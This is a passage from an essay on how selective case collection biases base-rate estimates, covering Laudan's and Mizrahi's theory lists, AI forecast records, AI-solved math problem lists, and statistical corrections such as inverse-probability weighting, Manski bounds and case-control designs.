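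The anthropic shadow would make an even larger difference. A strict believer in it would say that we can learn nothing about the risk from 81 inventions without an extinction, because no one could have observed anything else. The estimate would then stay at 50 percent under Freitas-Groff's prior, as in the top row, instead of falling to 0.61 percent.

Nomination also affects the estimate differently here than it did for sudden jumps. The number of extinctions stays at zero however many cases are added, so doubling a long list roughly halves the estimated risk instead of leaving it unchanged. An optimist can lower the estimate by nominating more harmless inventions, and a pessimist can raise it by defining "threatening" more strictly.

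The formula also assumes that every invention on the list was an equally good test. Someone might have imagined gunpowder ending the world, but no one had a practical way to kill everyone with it. If only 2 of the 81 inventions ever had a real chance of causing extinction, the other 79 are weak evidence about an invention that might, and the relevant figure under the same prior is about 17 percent rather than 0.61 percent.

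## Drawing cases from a written list instead of memory

Freitas-Groff's estimates ranged from 0.61 to 6.3 percent largely because he could decide which inventions to count. Researchers can remove most of that freedom by fixing a list of cases before they look at any outcomes, then using all of it or a random sample. Every case on the list then has the same inclusion probability, so selection doesn't depend on which outcomes people remember, and the ratio r is 1 within the list.

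A written list may be skewed, as the museum catalogue on the imaginary island was, but other people can examine it, ask why its compilers included what they did, and repeat the draw. Researchers have tried this approach with scientific theories, predictions, and open problems in mathematics.

### Laudan's list of false theories

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now consider false. They included the phlogiston theory, in which burning releases a substance from the fuel, and the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid. Laudan wrote that the list could go on "ad nauseam". He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that do not.

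Many philosophers take this as the basis of the pessimistic induction, the argument that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. It has the same form and weakness as the argument from past technology panics. Laudan's ratio of six to one means that about 86 percent of successful theories were false, but a list of false theories can't support any such figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where the ratio comes from and adds that nobody can check it without first agreeing on how to count theories and what makes one successful.

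An earlier version of the dispute took place in Paris in the 1890s, when several writers declared science bankrupt. Tolstoy complained in 1893 that every year people celebrated discoveries which even their promoters later admitted were ridiculous mistakes. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with cases of the opposite kind. In 1823 two scientists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had done it. Both sides had plenty of examples, but neither counted anything.

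### Forty theories drawn at random

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the examples with a sample. In a 2013 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Mizrahi collected 124 instances of "theory" from reference works, drew 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them by how scientists regard them today. For a 2016 follow-up, *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science for "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something a theory says exists).

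| | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries found | 124 | 1,046 |
| Entries drawn | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted | 29 | 32 |
| Abandoned | 6 | 3 |
| Debated | 5 | 5 |
| Share abandoned | 15% | 8% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 7–29% | 3–20% |

If six in every seven of the 2013 entries had been abandoned theories, the draw would have contained about 34 of them instead of 6. Even if all five debated theories eventually fail, the abandoned share would be 11 in 40, with an interval from 16 to 43 percent. Bad luck in the draw therefore can't explain the gap between Mizrahi's result and Laudan's guess.

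The philosopher K. Brad Wray replied that this was preliminary work, and that Mizrahi's samples of 40 theories and 40 scientific laws, both drawn in the same way, were too small to settle the matter. The intervals are wide, but a larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to the share of abandoned theories in the reference works. Mizrahi could have removed the sampling error by classifying all 124 entries, but the more serious doubts would have remained.

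### What a modern dictionary leaves out

People buy a physics dictionary to look up current physics, so a surviving theory gets an entry if it is at all useful, while an abandoned one usually has to be famous. Mizrahi points out that the three Oxford books do cover discarded theories, but this shows only that such theories had some chance of selection, not an equal chance. If surviving theories were five times as likely to have an entry, the 2013 odds of 6 abandoned to 29 accepted would correspond to 30 to 29 in the population, and just over half of the theories would be abandoned. Nobody has measured the actual multiple for any dictionary.

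The second problem is that most theories are young. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years. By his account, scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, in the period that produced the first 5 percent of scientific work. Seungbae Park, another critic of the pessimistic induction, argued that most successful theories have survived, since most theories date from the 20th century and scientists still accept most of those.

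The same growth could make science look far more reliable than it is. Suppose that no theory is permanent, and that in any year scientists have a 1 percent chance of abandoning each one, so that theories last a century on average. Suppose also that the number of new theories doubles every 20 years, which is growth of about 3.5 percent a year. The share of all theories ever proposed that scientists still accept is then:

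growth rate / (growth rate + abandonment rate) = 3.5 / (3.5 + 1) ≈ 78%

Mizrahi's two draws gave 72.5 and 80 percent, counting theories that had not yet failed as successes. These results are about what one would expect if every theory would eventually fail, because most would not have had time to do so. Kevin Kelly's chart of prohibited technologies had the opposite fault, since it left out bans that had not yet ended. The objection to Mizrahi's results is weaker if dictionary entries are older than the average theory, as they probably are. Recording when scientists first proposed each theory would show how much weaker.

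A theory's status can also change. Mizrahi's follow-up lists the Higgs boson as a current posit, but physicists announced its discovery only in July 2012, so a careful coder a year earlier would have had to class it as debated. The share of accepted theories therefore depends partly on when someone does the coding.

### Problems with the larger search

Wray had asked for more work with the same method, and the 1,046-entry search was meant to supply it, but its extra search terms changed what was being sampled. The 32 accepted posits include "cell", "oxidation", "polar lipid" and "molecule". Very few defenders of the pessimistic induction expect biologists to conclude that cells don't exist. Laudan's claim was about successful theories, whereas a dictionary search for "entity" returns much of the vocabulary of chemistry.

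Many of the entries would also be right or wrong together. Six of the 32 are "ion", "ion pair", "radical ion", "counterions", "ion atmosphere" and "ionization energy", and if ions did not exist, all six would be wrong. Chemists use both "mesomerism" and "resonance" for the same idea, so one posit may appear twice. The 40 entries therefore provide less information than 40 independent theories would, a problem the AI Impacts trends also had, and the true interval is wider than 3 to 20 percent.

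Some of the coding is also inconsistent. The multiverse is coded as debated in the dictionary sample but as current in a second sample, drawn from physics journals. "Jumping genes" are coded as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. According to a footnote, the caloric theory and phlogiston turned up in the dictionary sample, but the published table contains neither. None of these slips changes the overall picture, but the table has only three abandoned posits, so two omissions would matter a good deal.

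For the second sample, Mizrahi searched journal articles for the word "posit" and its variants. Fifty results from physics contained 42 current posits, and fifty from the life sciences contained 32. Mizrahi compared these figures with the 12 abandoned theories on Laudan's list and concluded that the history of science is not a graveyard of abandoned theories. But the length of Laudan's list depended on when Laudan stopped writing, so it doesn't measure how many theories scientists abandoned. The articles also dated only from 1982 onwards, and scientists of that period were unlikely to posit anything they had already given up.

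The paper's third test compared how often certain words appear in JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. "Oxygen" has become much more common than "phlogiston" since the 1800s, and "molecule" more common than "caloric". These trends would appear whether science usually discards its theories or keeps them. In each pair, Mizrahi already knew which idea had replaced the other, so the test selected on the outcome.

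### An older book

Most of these difficulties come from taking cases from modern books. A researcher could instead take a dictionary of science from 1900, number its theories, draw some at random and find out what became of them. Its editors couldn't favour theories that would survive until 2026, because they didn't know which ones would. Every theory drawn would also have had the same 126 years in which to fail.

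Such a study would show what happened to the science of 1900, and a defender of modern science could fairly answer that methods have improved since. The philosopher Michael Devitt, for example, argues that scientists have become much better at learning about things they cannot observe directly. Sampling theories from the 1875, 1900, 1925 and 1950 editions would test this. If Devitt is right, the share of theories abandoned within 50 years of each edition should fall from one edition to the next.

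Laudan wanted to show that success is a poor sign of truth, but the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out that this doesn't follow from the share of successful theories that were false, even if that share is known exactly. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5 percent of the 980 false ones succeed by luck. Then 49 false theories and 20 true ones succeed. Most successful theories are false, but a successful theory has a 29 percent chance of being true, compared with 2 percent for theories overall. To detect this difference, a researcher has to sample unsuccessful theories as well as successful ones, for the same reason that a study of warnings has to include technologies nobody warned about.

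Laudan's list is still useful against the claim that success guarantees truth, because one good counterexample refutes that claim. Later philosophers have improved the list for this purpose. Peter Vickers compiled 20 cases in which false assumptions seem to have led to impressive predictions, including an early quantum theory of the hydrogen spectrum. These cases are harder to dismiss than phlogiston, but they were collected as counterexamples and so are not a representative sample of successful theories.

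### Scoring old forecasts

Famous failed predictions, such as Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, are easy to recall, but people have little reason to repeat forecasts that were roughly right. One remedy is to gather forecasts from old documents and check them all. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes one such study, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed in August 2012 for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense.

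Mullins examined whether past technology forecasts could be evaluated systematically. A forecast's method and how far ahead it reached mattered more than most of its other features. Forecasters who extended numerical trends predicted timing better than those who relied on opinion. Mullins also warned against forecasts that give no date, quantity or checkable event.

A researcher can score only the forecasts that are specific enough to check, so vague ones drop out of the track record even if they were in the original list. People who extrapolate a trend have to state a number and a year, whereas an expert giving an opinion can say that a technology will become important in the coming decades. If opinion-based forecasts drop out more often, the ones that remain may not represent the rest. They could be worse because the forecasters were overconfident, or better because they knew enough to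 be specific. A fair comparison of trend extrapolation and expert opinion would report how many forecasts of each type could not be scored.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

AI forecasting has an unusually long record of public failure. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a systematic literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made between the 1950s and 2012, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

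Turning these 95 statements into dates took some judgment. "Within thirty years" could mean any time in that period or the end of it. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he used either a date the person had given or the midpoint of a range. He included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, even though he no longer believed it, and classed it as non-expert.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that the experts disagreed widely and that their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as those that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how a spreadsheet was built and interpreted, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Readers could find the error because the data were public, which is a considerable advantage of a written list.

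AI predictions old enough to have failed looked much like the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions were probably wrong in similar ways. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because of selection bias.

In an invented example of this selection, at the start of every decade from 1960 to 2010, one person predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 30 and a third in 90. By 2012, 8 of the 18 predictions have come due (five 10-year and three 30-year ones), and all 8 are wrong because AI has not arrived. If it arrives in 2030, the 30-year prediction made in 2000 will have been exactly right, but a researcher working in 2012 could not have counted it as a success. Until an event happens, every prediction of its date that has come due is wrong, however skilled the forecasters are.

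The full set also changes the popular story that AI researchers have always promised too much too soon. AI Impacts' edited version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, contains only six predictions from before 1980. These six were probably too early as a group, but later predictions do not show this pattern. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's data appear to include the whole survey as one prediction. Counting statements rather than people therefore makes the early forecasters look rash, even though most of them were fairly cautious.

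Wang and Potter could search only what people had published. People who think AI is close may have more reason to write about it than people who think it is a century away. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* says publication bias should favour early dates for this reason, and notes that surveys, which also reach people who would not publish a prediction, give somewhat later dates than public statements do. Surveys have their own selection effect, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

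The edited MIRI data don't support the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit them. Anyone can think of a futurist who fits the law, but if it were true, older people should have predicted AI much sooner than younger ones did. The correlation between a person's age and the number of years until their predicted date was −0.017.

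### A forecast registered in advance

If someone records the questions in advance, nobody needs to search old documents for forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes each question's wording, possible answers and closing date before anyone knows the result. One of its questions from 2026, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, asked how many problems on a particular list of unsolved mathematical problems AI systems would have solved by 1 May 2026.

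The 118 forecasters gave a probability of 29 percent to two problems and 8 percent to more than two, which left about 63 percent for one or fewer, the correct answer. Their Brier score, a common measure of accuracy that adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, was 0.23. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the three answers the same probability would have scored 0.67.

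Citing this one question alone as evidence that people forecast AI well would be another case of nomination. A proper record would include every question about AI that closed in a chosen period, and would need some that look more than a few months ahead. The forecasters were right to expect little by May, but in October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in a single day. A record of only short-range questions from the spring would not have shown how fast things were about to change.

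### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of study because mathematicians write down their open problems before anyone solves them, and it is easier to tell whether a proof exists than whether a warning was justified. djbinder (2026) used this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* to measure the recent wave of AI results. Those results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models. People who follow the subject could easily name ten such successes but would have trouble naming ten famous problems that AI had tried and failed to solve.

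To avoid relying on memory, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many had been solved. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

Problems still make the top 100 by being famous, but here fame is part of the definition of the population. A problem gets onto the list because people wrote about it, whether or not AI later solved it. The count covers all 100 problems, including the 68 that nobody solved in those months, so it has no sampling error.

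This separation holds only if djbinder ranked the problems on papers that appeared before the solutions did. Suppose the 100th problem has 60 mentions and the 120th has 50. Someone solves the 120th in September, and by December, 15 papers have discussed the proof. With 65 mentions, the solved problem enters the top 100 and pushes out an unsolved one. Unsolved problems don't gain mentions this way, so a ranking that includes such papers would raise the share of solved ones. The effect would be largest for problems near 100th place and negligible for the Riemann hypothesis, which would be near the top of any ranking. Ranking the problems twice, once on papers up to May 2026 and once on all papers, would show how many of the 32 made the list because they had been solved.

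Other lists give lower shares. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's 6 October release, which covered 372 problems, and reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The 372 include 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking based on language models' pairwise judgments of importance.

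| List | What decides entry | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's top 100 | Mentions in papers | 32 in six months | 32% |
| ProofAtlas top 500 | Importance as judged by language models | 90 in OpenAI's release | 18% |
| Problems OpenAI posed | OpenAI's choice | 372, including partial results | 9% |
| Problems OpenAI posed | OpenAI's choice | About 234 fully solved | 6% |

The shares differ partly because djbinder counted six months of results from everybody, while the other rows cover one release by one company. They also describe different populations. None of them is a general rate at which AI solves mathematical problems, and a writer could pick either a striking figure or a modest one from this table. Stating which list a figure comes from prevents most of the confusion. The 4,000 is especially valuable because companies seldom say how many problems their systems attempted.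 Without it, readers would know of 372 successes and could only guess how many attempts failed.

The denominators also helped to settle whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which refute a conjecture without requiring much theory. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 problems, or 21 percent. The impression that AI mainly found counterexamples probably came from a few memorable cases.

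### Lists that change, and lists that cause change

If the editors of a list of open problems delete each problem once somebody solves it, the list no longer records any successes. A researcher who downloaded such a list in December 2026 would find no problems on it that AI had solved. ProofAtlas avoids this by dating each edition, keeping its ranks fixed, and leaving problems from earlier editions available after someone resolves them. Historians face the same difficulty with catalogues of current weapons or approved medicines, so old editions are worth looking for.

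Epoch AI built a list of problems specifically to serve as a denominator. *About FrontierMath* explains that impressive AI results had been appearing for some time, but it was hard to tell how common they were among problems that mathematicians care about. The *FrontierMath* announcement describes the list as research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, all still unsolved at release. A computer program must be able to check any proposed answer, which excludes many great conjectures because a solution would be a long proof. The list may therefore be of little use for measuring progress on those conjectures.

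Publishing a list can also affect what happens to the cases on it. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste a problem from it into a language model and wait. Listed problems will therefore get more attempts than unlisted ones of the same difficulty, and AI will solve more of them. To measure the effect, an organiser could publish a random half of a new list, keep the other half private for a year, and then give both halves to the same AI system. Collectors of historical cases don't have this problem, because listing a past case can't change its outcome. People who keep lists of current AI warnings do, because a warning on a well-known list may get more attention from the people who could prevent the harm.

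### What to decide before the search

The same precautions would work for the disputed claims about technology. Suppose a researcher wants to test Andreessen's claim that every important new technology sets off a moral panic. A *search rule* might be to list every invention with its own article in the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, number the articles, and draw some with a random number generator. For each invention drawn, the researcher would search the same three digitised newspapers over the ten years after it first went on sale, using the same search words, and read the first 50 results.

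Such a rule has to cover both how researchers choose inventions and how they search for alarm about each one. If they draw inventions at random but then look for alarm wherever it seems likely, they will spend a week in the archives on railways and ten minutes on the safety pin. Railways would then appear to have caused more panic partly because the researchers looked harder for it. The encyclopaedia also favours inventions that British editors thought important in 1911, but the debate about AI risk could not have influenced their selection.

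The next step is to set a *stopping rule*, which fixes the number of cases in advance. About 200 cases are enough to estimate a share near 15 percent to within 5 percentage points, and about 540 are enough to estimate it to within 3. Researchers who decide when to stop as they go can bias the result toward the answer they want. Suppose that half of all past warnings were false alarms, and that someone codes random warnings one at a time, up to 100, stopping as soon as false alarms are in the majority. They have a 92 percent chance of reaching that majority. Someone who wanted to show that most warnings came true would have the same chance of success, and both could truthfully report that they drew their cases at random.

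*Advance registration* means depositing both rules and the coding rule in a public archive that records the date. Registration works best for forecasts, where nobody knows the outcomes yet. Historians already know the outcomes of many of their cases, and a researcher could choose the 1911 encyclopaedia because it lists few dangerous chemicals. A registered plan can't prevent this, but it stops the researcher from trying five encyclopaedias and reporting the most convenient one. A critic and a supporter of the claim could reduce the remaining risk by agreeing on the source before either opens it.

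The last requirement is a *log of exclusions*. Some articles will describe a scientific principle instead of an invention, two may cover the same machine, and for others the newspapers will be missing. Each omission may be reasonable, but if the missing newspapers come mostly from towns where a factory exploded, the remaining cases will make the inventions look safer than they were. The log should therefore list every number the generator drew, the article it pointed to, and the reason for any exclusion. Such a log would have shown readers of Mizrahi's follow-up what happened to phlogiston.

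## Weighting and bounding a biased case set

A search rule helps only people who have not yet collected their cases. The AI Impacts trends and the published lists of past warnings already exist, and replacing them with random samples would take a lot of work. Researchers can instead try to correct them, either by counting some cases more heavily or by working out how much the missing cases could change the answer.

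### Giving each case a weight

Suppose that an obscure technology had a 2 percent chance of getting into a case set. Each one that did get in then represents about 50 in the population, so a researcher estimating a base rate should count it 50 times. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, turned this reasoning into an estimator that statisticians still use. It gives every case a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability:

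estimated base rate = total weight of the cases with the outcome / size of the population

The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary technologies, of which 100 are famous.

| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in the population | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Technologies in the case set | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Inclusion probability | 40% | 2% | |
| Weight of each case | 2.5 | 50 | |
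| Jumps in the case set | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Estimated jumps in the population | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Jumps make up 22 percent of the case set (13 of 58), but the weighted estimate is 8 percent (80 of 1,000). The correction is large because famous technologies jumped much more often than obscure ones and were 20 times as likely to get into the set.

Dagdoug and Haziza explain in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) that such estimates are right on average as long as every member of the population has some chance of inclusion. Survey organisations set the inclusion probabilities themselves, but a historian has to estimate the probability that someone would suggest the cotton gin to AI Impacts from a proxy for fame, such as citations or views of a technology's Wikipedia page. In the example, the historian could split a reference list of 1,000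 technologies by page views and check how many in each group are in the case set.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of scientists, did something similar. The survey team knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier use of AI of everyone they had contacted, including the people who never replied. They used this information to estimate how likely each person was to respond, with a separate model for each field, and then repeated their main analysis with weights.

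A historian can estimate how likely a technology was to enter the case set without knowing which technologies on the reference list jumped in performance. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) deals with surveys whose participants were not randomly selected. It estimates their inclusion probabilities, which requires a second, random sample that records people's background characteristics but not the outcome. For technologies, a historian could build this second sample by drawing 300 domains from the patent list that Singh and colleagues compiled and looking up only their page views, which is much quicker than plotting the performance of 300 technologies.

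The estimate can be unstable when some inclusion probabilities are very small. In the table, one obscure technology accounts for 50 of the 80 estimated jumps. If by chance the set had contained no obscure jumps, the estimate would have been 3 percent, and with two it would have been 13 percent. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) suggests setting a minimum for the probabilities. With a minimum of 5 percent, each obscure case would count 20 times instead of 50, and the three estimates would be 3, 5 and 7 percent. These estimates vary less but are too low on average, since the true rate is 8 percent.

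Weighting by page views also can't correct for what people were asked to suggest. AI Impacts offered a bounty for sudden progress, so an obscure technology that jumped was probably more likely to enter the set than an equally obscure one that didn't. If it was ten times as likely, about 7 of the 18 obscure technologies in the set would be ones that jumped. The weighted estimate of the share of obscure technologies that jumped would then be 37 percent, when the true share would be about 6 percent.

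Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of inclusion. Dagdoug and Haziza give the example of households without internet access in a web survey. Giving more weight to the households that answered can't show how the others would have answered. Suppose another 500 technologies left no record. The weights in the table would still add up to 1,000, and the estimate would still be 8 percent. But the true share among all 1,500 could be anything from 5 percent, if none of the lost technologies jumped, to 39 percent, if all of them did. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) points out that this problem remains even if the researcher knows the exact inclusion probability of every case in the set.

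### Trying several values of r

When there is no good way to estimate inclusion probabilities, a researcher can calculate what the base rate would be under different assumptions about r, the ratio that measures nomination bias. This is called a sensitivity analysis. If s is the share of cases in the set with the outcome, reversing the odds formula gives:

base rate = s / (s + r(1 − s))

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 32 percent of its trends. The table shows the corrected share for five values of r. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, with both ends corrected in the same way.

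| Chance of inclusion for a jumpy trend, relative to other trends (r) | Corrected share | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 48% | 32–64% |
| Equally likely | 32% | 19–47% |
| 2 times as likely | 19% | 10–31% |
| 5 times as likely | 8.6% | 4–15% |
| 10 times as likely | 4.5% | 2–8% |

The first row covers the case where the study missed jumps because the data around them were poor. But the researchers were explicitly looking for jumps, so r was probably above 1.

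In a comment on Sempere's survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an AI Impacts researcher said the team did some quick reading about each suggestion before deciding whether to collect data. The biases from successive steps multiply, so if the suggestions and the quick reading each favoured jumpy trends by 2 to 1, r would be 4 and the corrected share would be about 11 percent.

Sempere's guess that 4 of 50 technologies would pass AI Impacts' test provides a rough estimate of r. If the true base rate is 8 percent, r must have been about 5.4 to produce a share of 32 percent. But the confidence interval for 4 out of 50 runs from about 3 to 19 percent, which corresponds to r from about 14 down to 2. Sempere also counted whole technologies, whereas AI Impacts counted trends in particular metrics. The comparison is therefore evidence that r is more than 1, but only weak evidence about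 whether it is closer to 2 or 10.

We can also start from a claim and use the formula to find the value of r at which the claim fails. For example, the claim that at least 10 percent of technological trends have a large jump holds only if r is at most 4.2. A critic can then argue about whether that limit is plausible.

Lists of warnings should be corrected in the same way. In Hansen and Tickner's review, 27 percent of the resolved cases were false alarms, counting alarms that regulators ignored. If critics of regulation were three times as likely to list a false alarm as a real danger, the corrected figure is 11 percent. If they were half as likely to list a false alarm as a real danger, because they overlooked needless rules about obscure products, it is 42 percent.

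### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumption about the missing cases. AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and found large robust jumps in 12. Suppose there were 500 trends it could have studied. The base rate would then be between 2.4 percent (12 in 500), if none of the other 462 had such a jump, and about 95 percent (474 in 500), if all of them did.

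Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general rule:

lowest possible base rate = share with the outcome among observed cases × fraction observed

highest possible base rate = lowest possible base rate + fraction missing

The width of the range therefore always equals the fraction of the population that is missing, here 92 percent. To narrow the range to 10 percentage points, AI Impacts would have to study 450 of the 500 trends. The range of 5 to 41 percent for the 88 alleged false alarms comes from the same calculation, with the 32 unresolved cases treated as missing.

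The result also depends on the population size, which is a guess here. With 5,000 trends instead of 500, the range would be 0.2 to 99.5 percent. A researcher might estimate the population size by capture-recapture, but would then have to allow for the error in that estimate.

The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up because they were often too conservative. Manski thinks researchers should accept a wide range if that is all they can justify. The usual alternative is to assume that data are missing at random, meaning that whether a case is missing has nothing to do with its outcome. Anyone who quotes the 32 percent figure as the base rate for technology in general makes this assumption, which is very implausible for a set that people built by looking for jumps.

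There are also options between these extremes. If the unseen trends jumped no more often than the ones AI Impacts studied, the upper limit falls from 95 percent to 32 percent. AI Impacts relies on a similar assumption when it describes its figure as a loose upper bound. If the unseen trends also jumped at least a tenth as often as the studied ones, the lower limit rises from 2.4 to about 5 percent. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Readers who accept only the first assumption can still use the range from 2.4 to 32 percent.

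Manski also combines ranges from different groups. In one of his examples, the data on three doctors' patients imply survival rates of 40–70 percent, 20–60 percent and 50–100 percent. If it is reasonable to assume that all three groups have the same survival rate, that rate must be between 50 and 60 percent, where all three ranges overlap. The narrowest range, 40–70 percent, doesn't affect this result. Historians could do the same with industries or countries, but they would need a good reason to think that the groups shared a base rate. If the ranges had no values in common, that assumption would be wrong.

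*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, in its simplest setting, nobody can narrow the range without further information or assumptions, and proposes using AI-generated measurements to supply that information. A language model could, for instance, read about all 500 trends and guess which had jumped. But language models are trained on much more text about famous technologies than obscure ones, so their mistakes might follow the same pattern as those in people's memories.

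### Sampling by outcome on purpose

A study can select cases by their outcome and still be sound. Medical researchers do this deliberately in *case-control studies*, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the same approach for studying wars. Of their 303,814 yearly records for pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 involved a war. Researchers could collect new information on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which would save up to 99 percent of the variable cost.

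In the population of 1,000 technologies used earlier to compare lists of warnings, 50 did serious harm and 950 did not. Suppose a researcher studies all 50 harmful technologies and a random tenth of the others.

| | Harmful, in population | Harmful, in sample | Harmless, in population | Harmless, in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | 30 | 30 | 170 | 17 |
| **Nobody warned** | 20 | 20 | 780 | 78 |

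In the raw sample, 30 of the 47 technologies with warnings (64 percent) did serious harm, while the true figure is 15 percent. Technologies with warnings also appear about three times as likely to do serious harm as those without, when they are really six times as likely.

But the *odds ratio* is correct. In the sample, the odds of harm are 30:17 with a warning and 20:78 without one, and the first is 6.9 times the second. In the population, the odds are 30:170 and 20:780, and the ratio is again 6.9. Sampling only one in ten harmless technologies made both odds ten times too high, so the error cancels out in the ratio.

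To recover the actual risks, the researcher needs to know the base rate from some other source. King and Zeng use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as an intercept plus a slope for each explanatory variable. The slopes need no correction for this kind of sampling. The intercept does:

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the base rate in the population, and ȳ is the share of the sample that has the outcome. In the example, τ is 0.05 and ȳ is 50/145, or 0.345, so the quantity in square brackets is 10 and its logarithm is 2.30. Subtracting this from the estimated intercept, ln(20/78) or −1.36, gives a corrected intercept of −3.66, which corresponds to a 2.5 percent risk for a technology that nobody warned about. Adding the slope for a warning, ln(6.9) or 1.93, gives a risk of 15 percent, and both risks match those in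 the population.

If the researcher had the wrong base rate, the corrected risks would be wrong too, as the next table shows.

| Assumed base rate of serious harm | Risk without a warning | Risk with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 11% | 46% |

The 145 technologies are equally consistent with all three rows, and the odds ratio is 6.9 in each. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree on how informative warnings are and still disagree greatly about how dangerous a particular technology is. King and Zeng mention a version of their method that accepts a range for the base rate, which suits historical questions better than a single figure.

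The method also requires the researcher to choose both groups without regard to the explanatory variables. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole country. Only the patients have to seek medical care and get the right tests to enter the study, so any habit common among people who see doctors could look like a cause of cancer.

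Combining *Late Lessons* with Pessimists Archive would be even worse. Neither includes technologies that nobody warned about, so a researcher couldn't calculate an odds ratio. It would be better to find harmful technologies in sources that don't depend on early warnings, such as court records or accident statistics, and draw the harmless ones from an encyclopaedia. The researcher would then search the same newspapers for warnings about both groups. King and Zeng suggest starting with about as many cases without the outcome as with it. Collecting more than two to five times as many cases without it is seldom worthwhile.

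### Methods from meta-analysis

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies of the same question, so publication bias can distort it. Statisticians have been designing corrections for this bias for more than 40 years. The corrections use each study's effect size, such as how much a drug reduces the risk of death, and its standard error, which measures how imprecise the result is.

*Trim and fill* starts from a graph of effect sizes against precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, so the graph should look like a funnel. If small studies are missing from one side, the method estimates how many and corrects the average for them. A related method, PET-PEESE, fits a line or curve through the graph to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found.

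Both methods assume that missing studies cause a lopsided funnel. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, notes that small studies can have larger effects for genuine reasons, such as when researchers can afford to test an expensive treatment on only a few people. Trim and fill has also performed poorly in simulations, where researchers create artificial studies and so know the right answer. Li and Liu (2025), in *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model*, report that it often finds "missing" studies when there is no bias. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) found that the method's error grew as the true effects varied more from study to study, and historical cases probably vary far more than trials of one drug.

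*Selection models* describe how a study's result affects its chance of publication. One common version, which draws on work by the statistician Larry Hedges, estimates the average effect, how much the effects vary, and how much less likely a study is to be published if its result is not statistically significant. Most selection models assume that the true effects are independent and normally distributed, and they can need many studies to work well.

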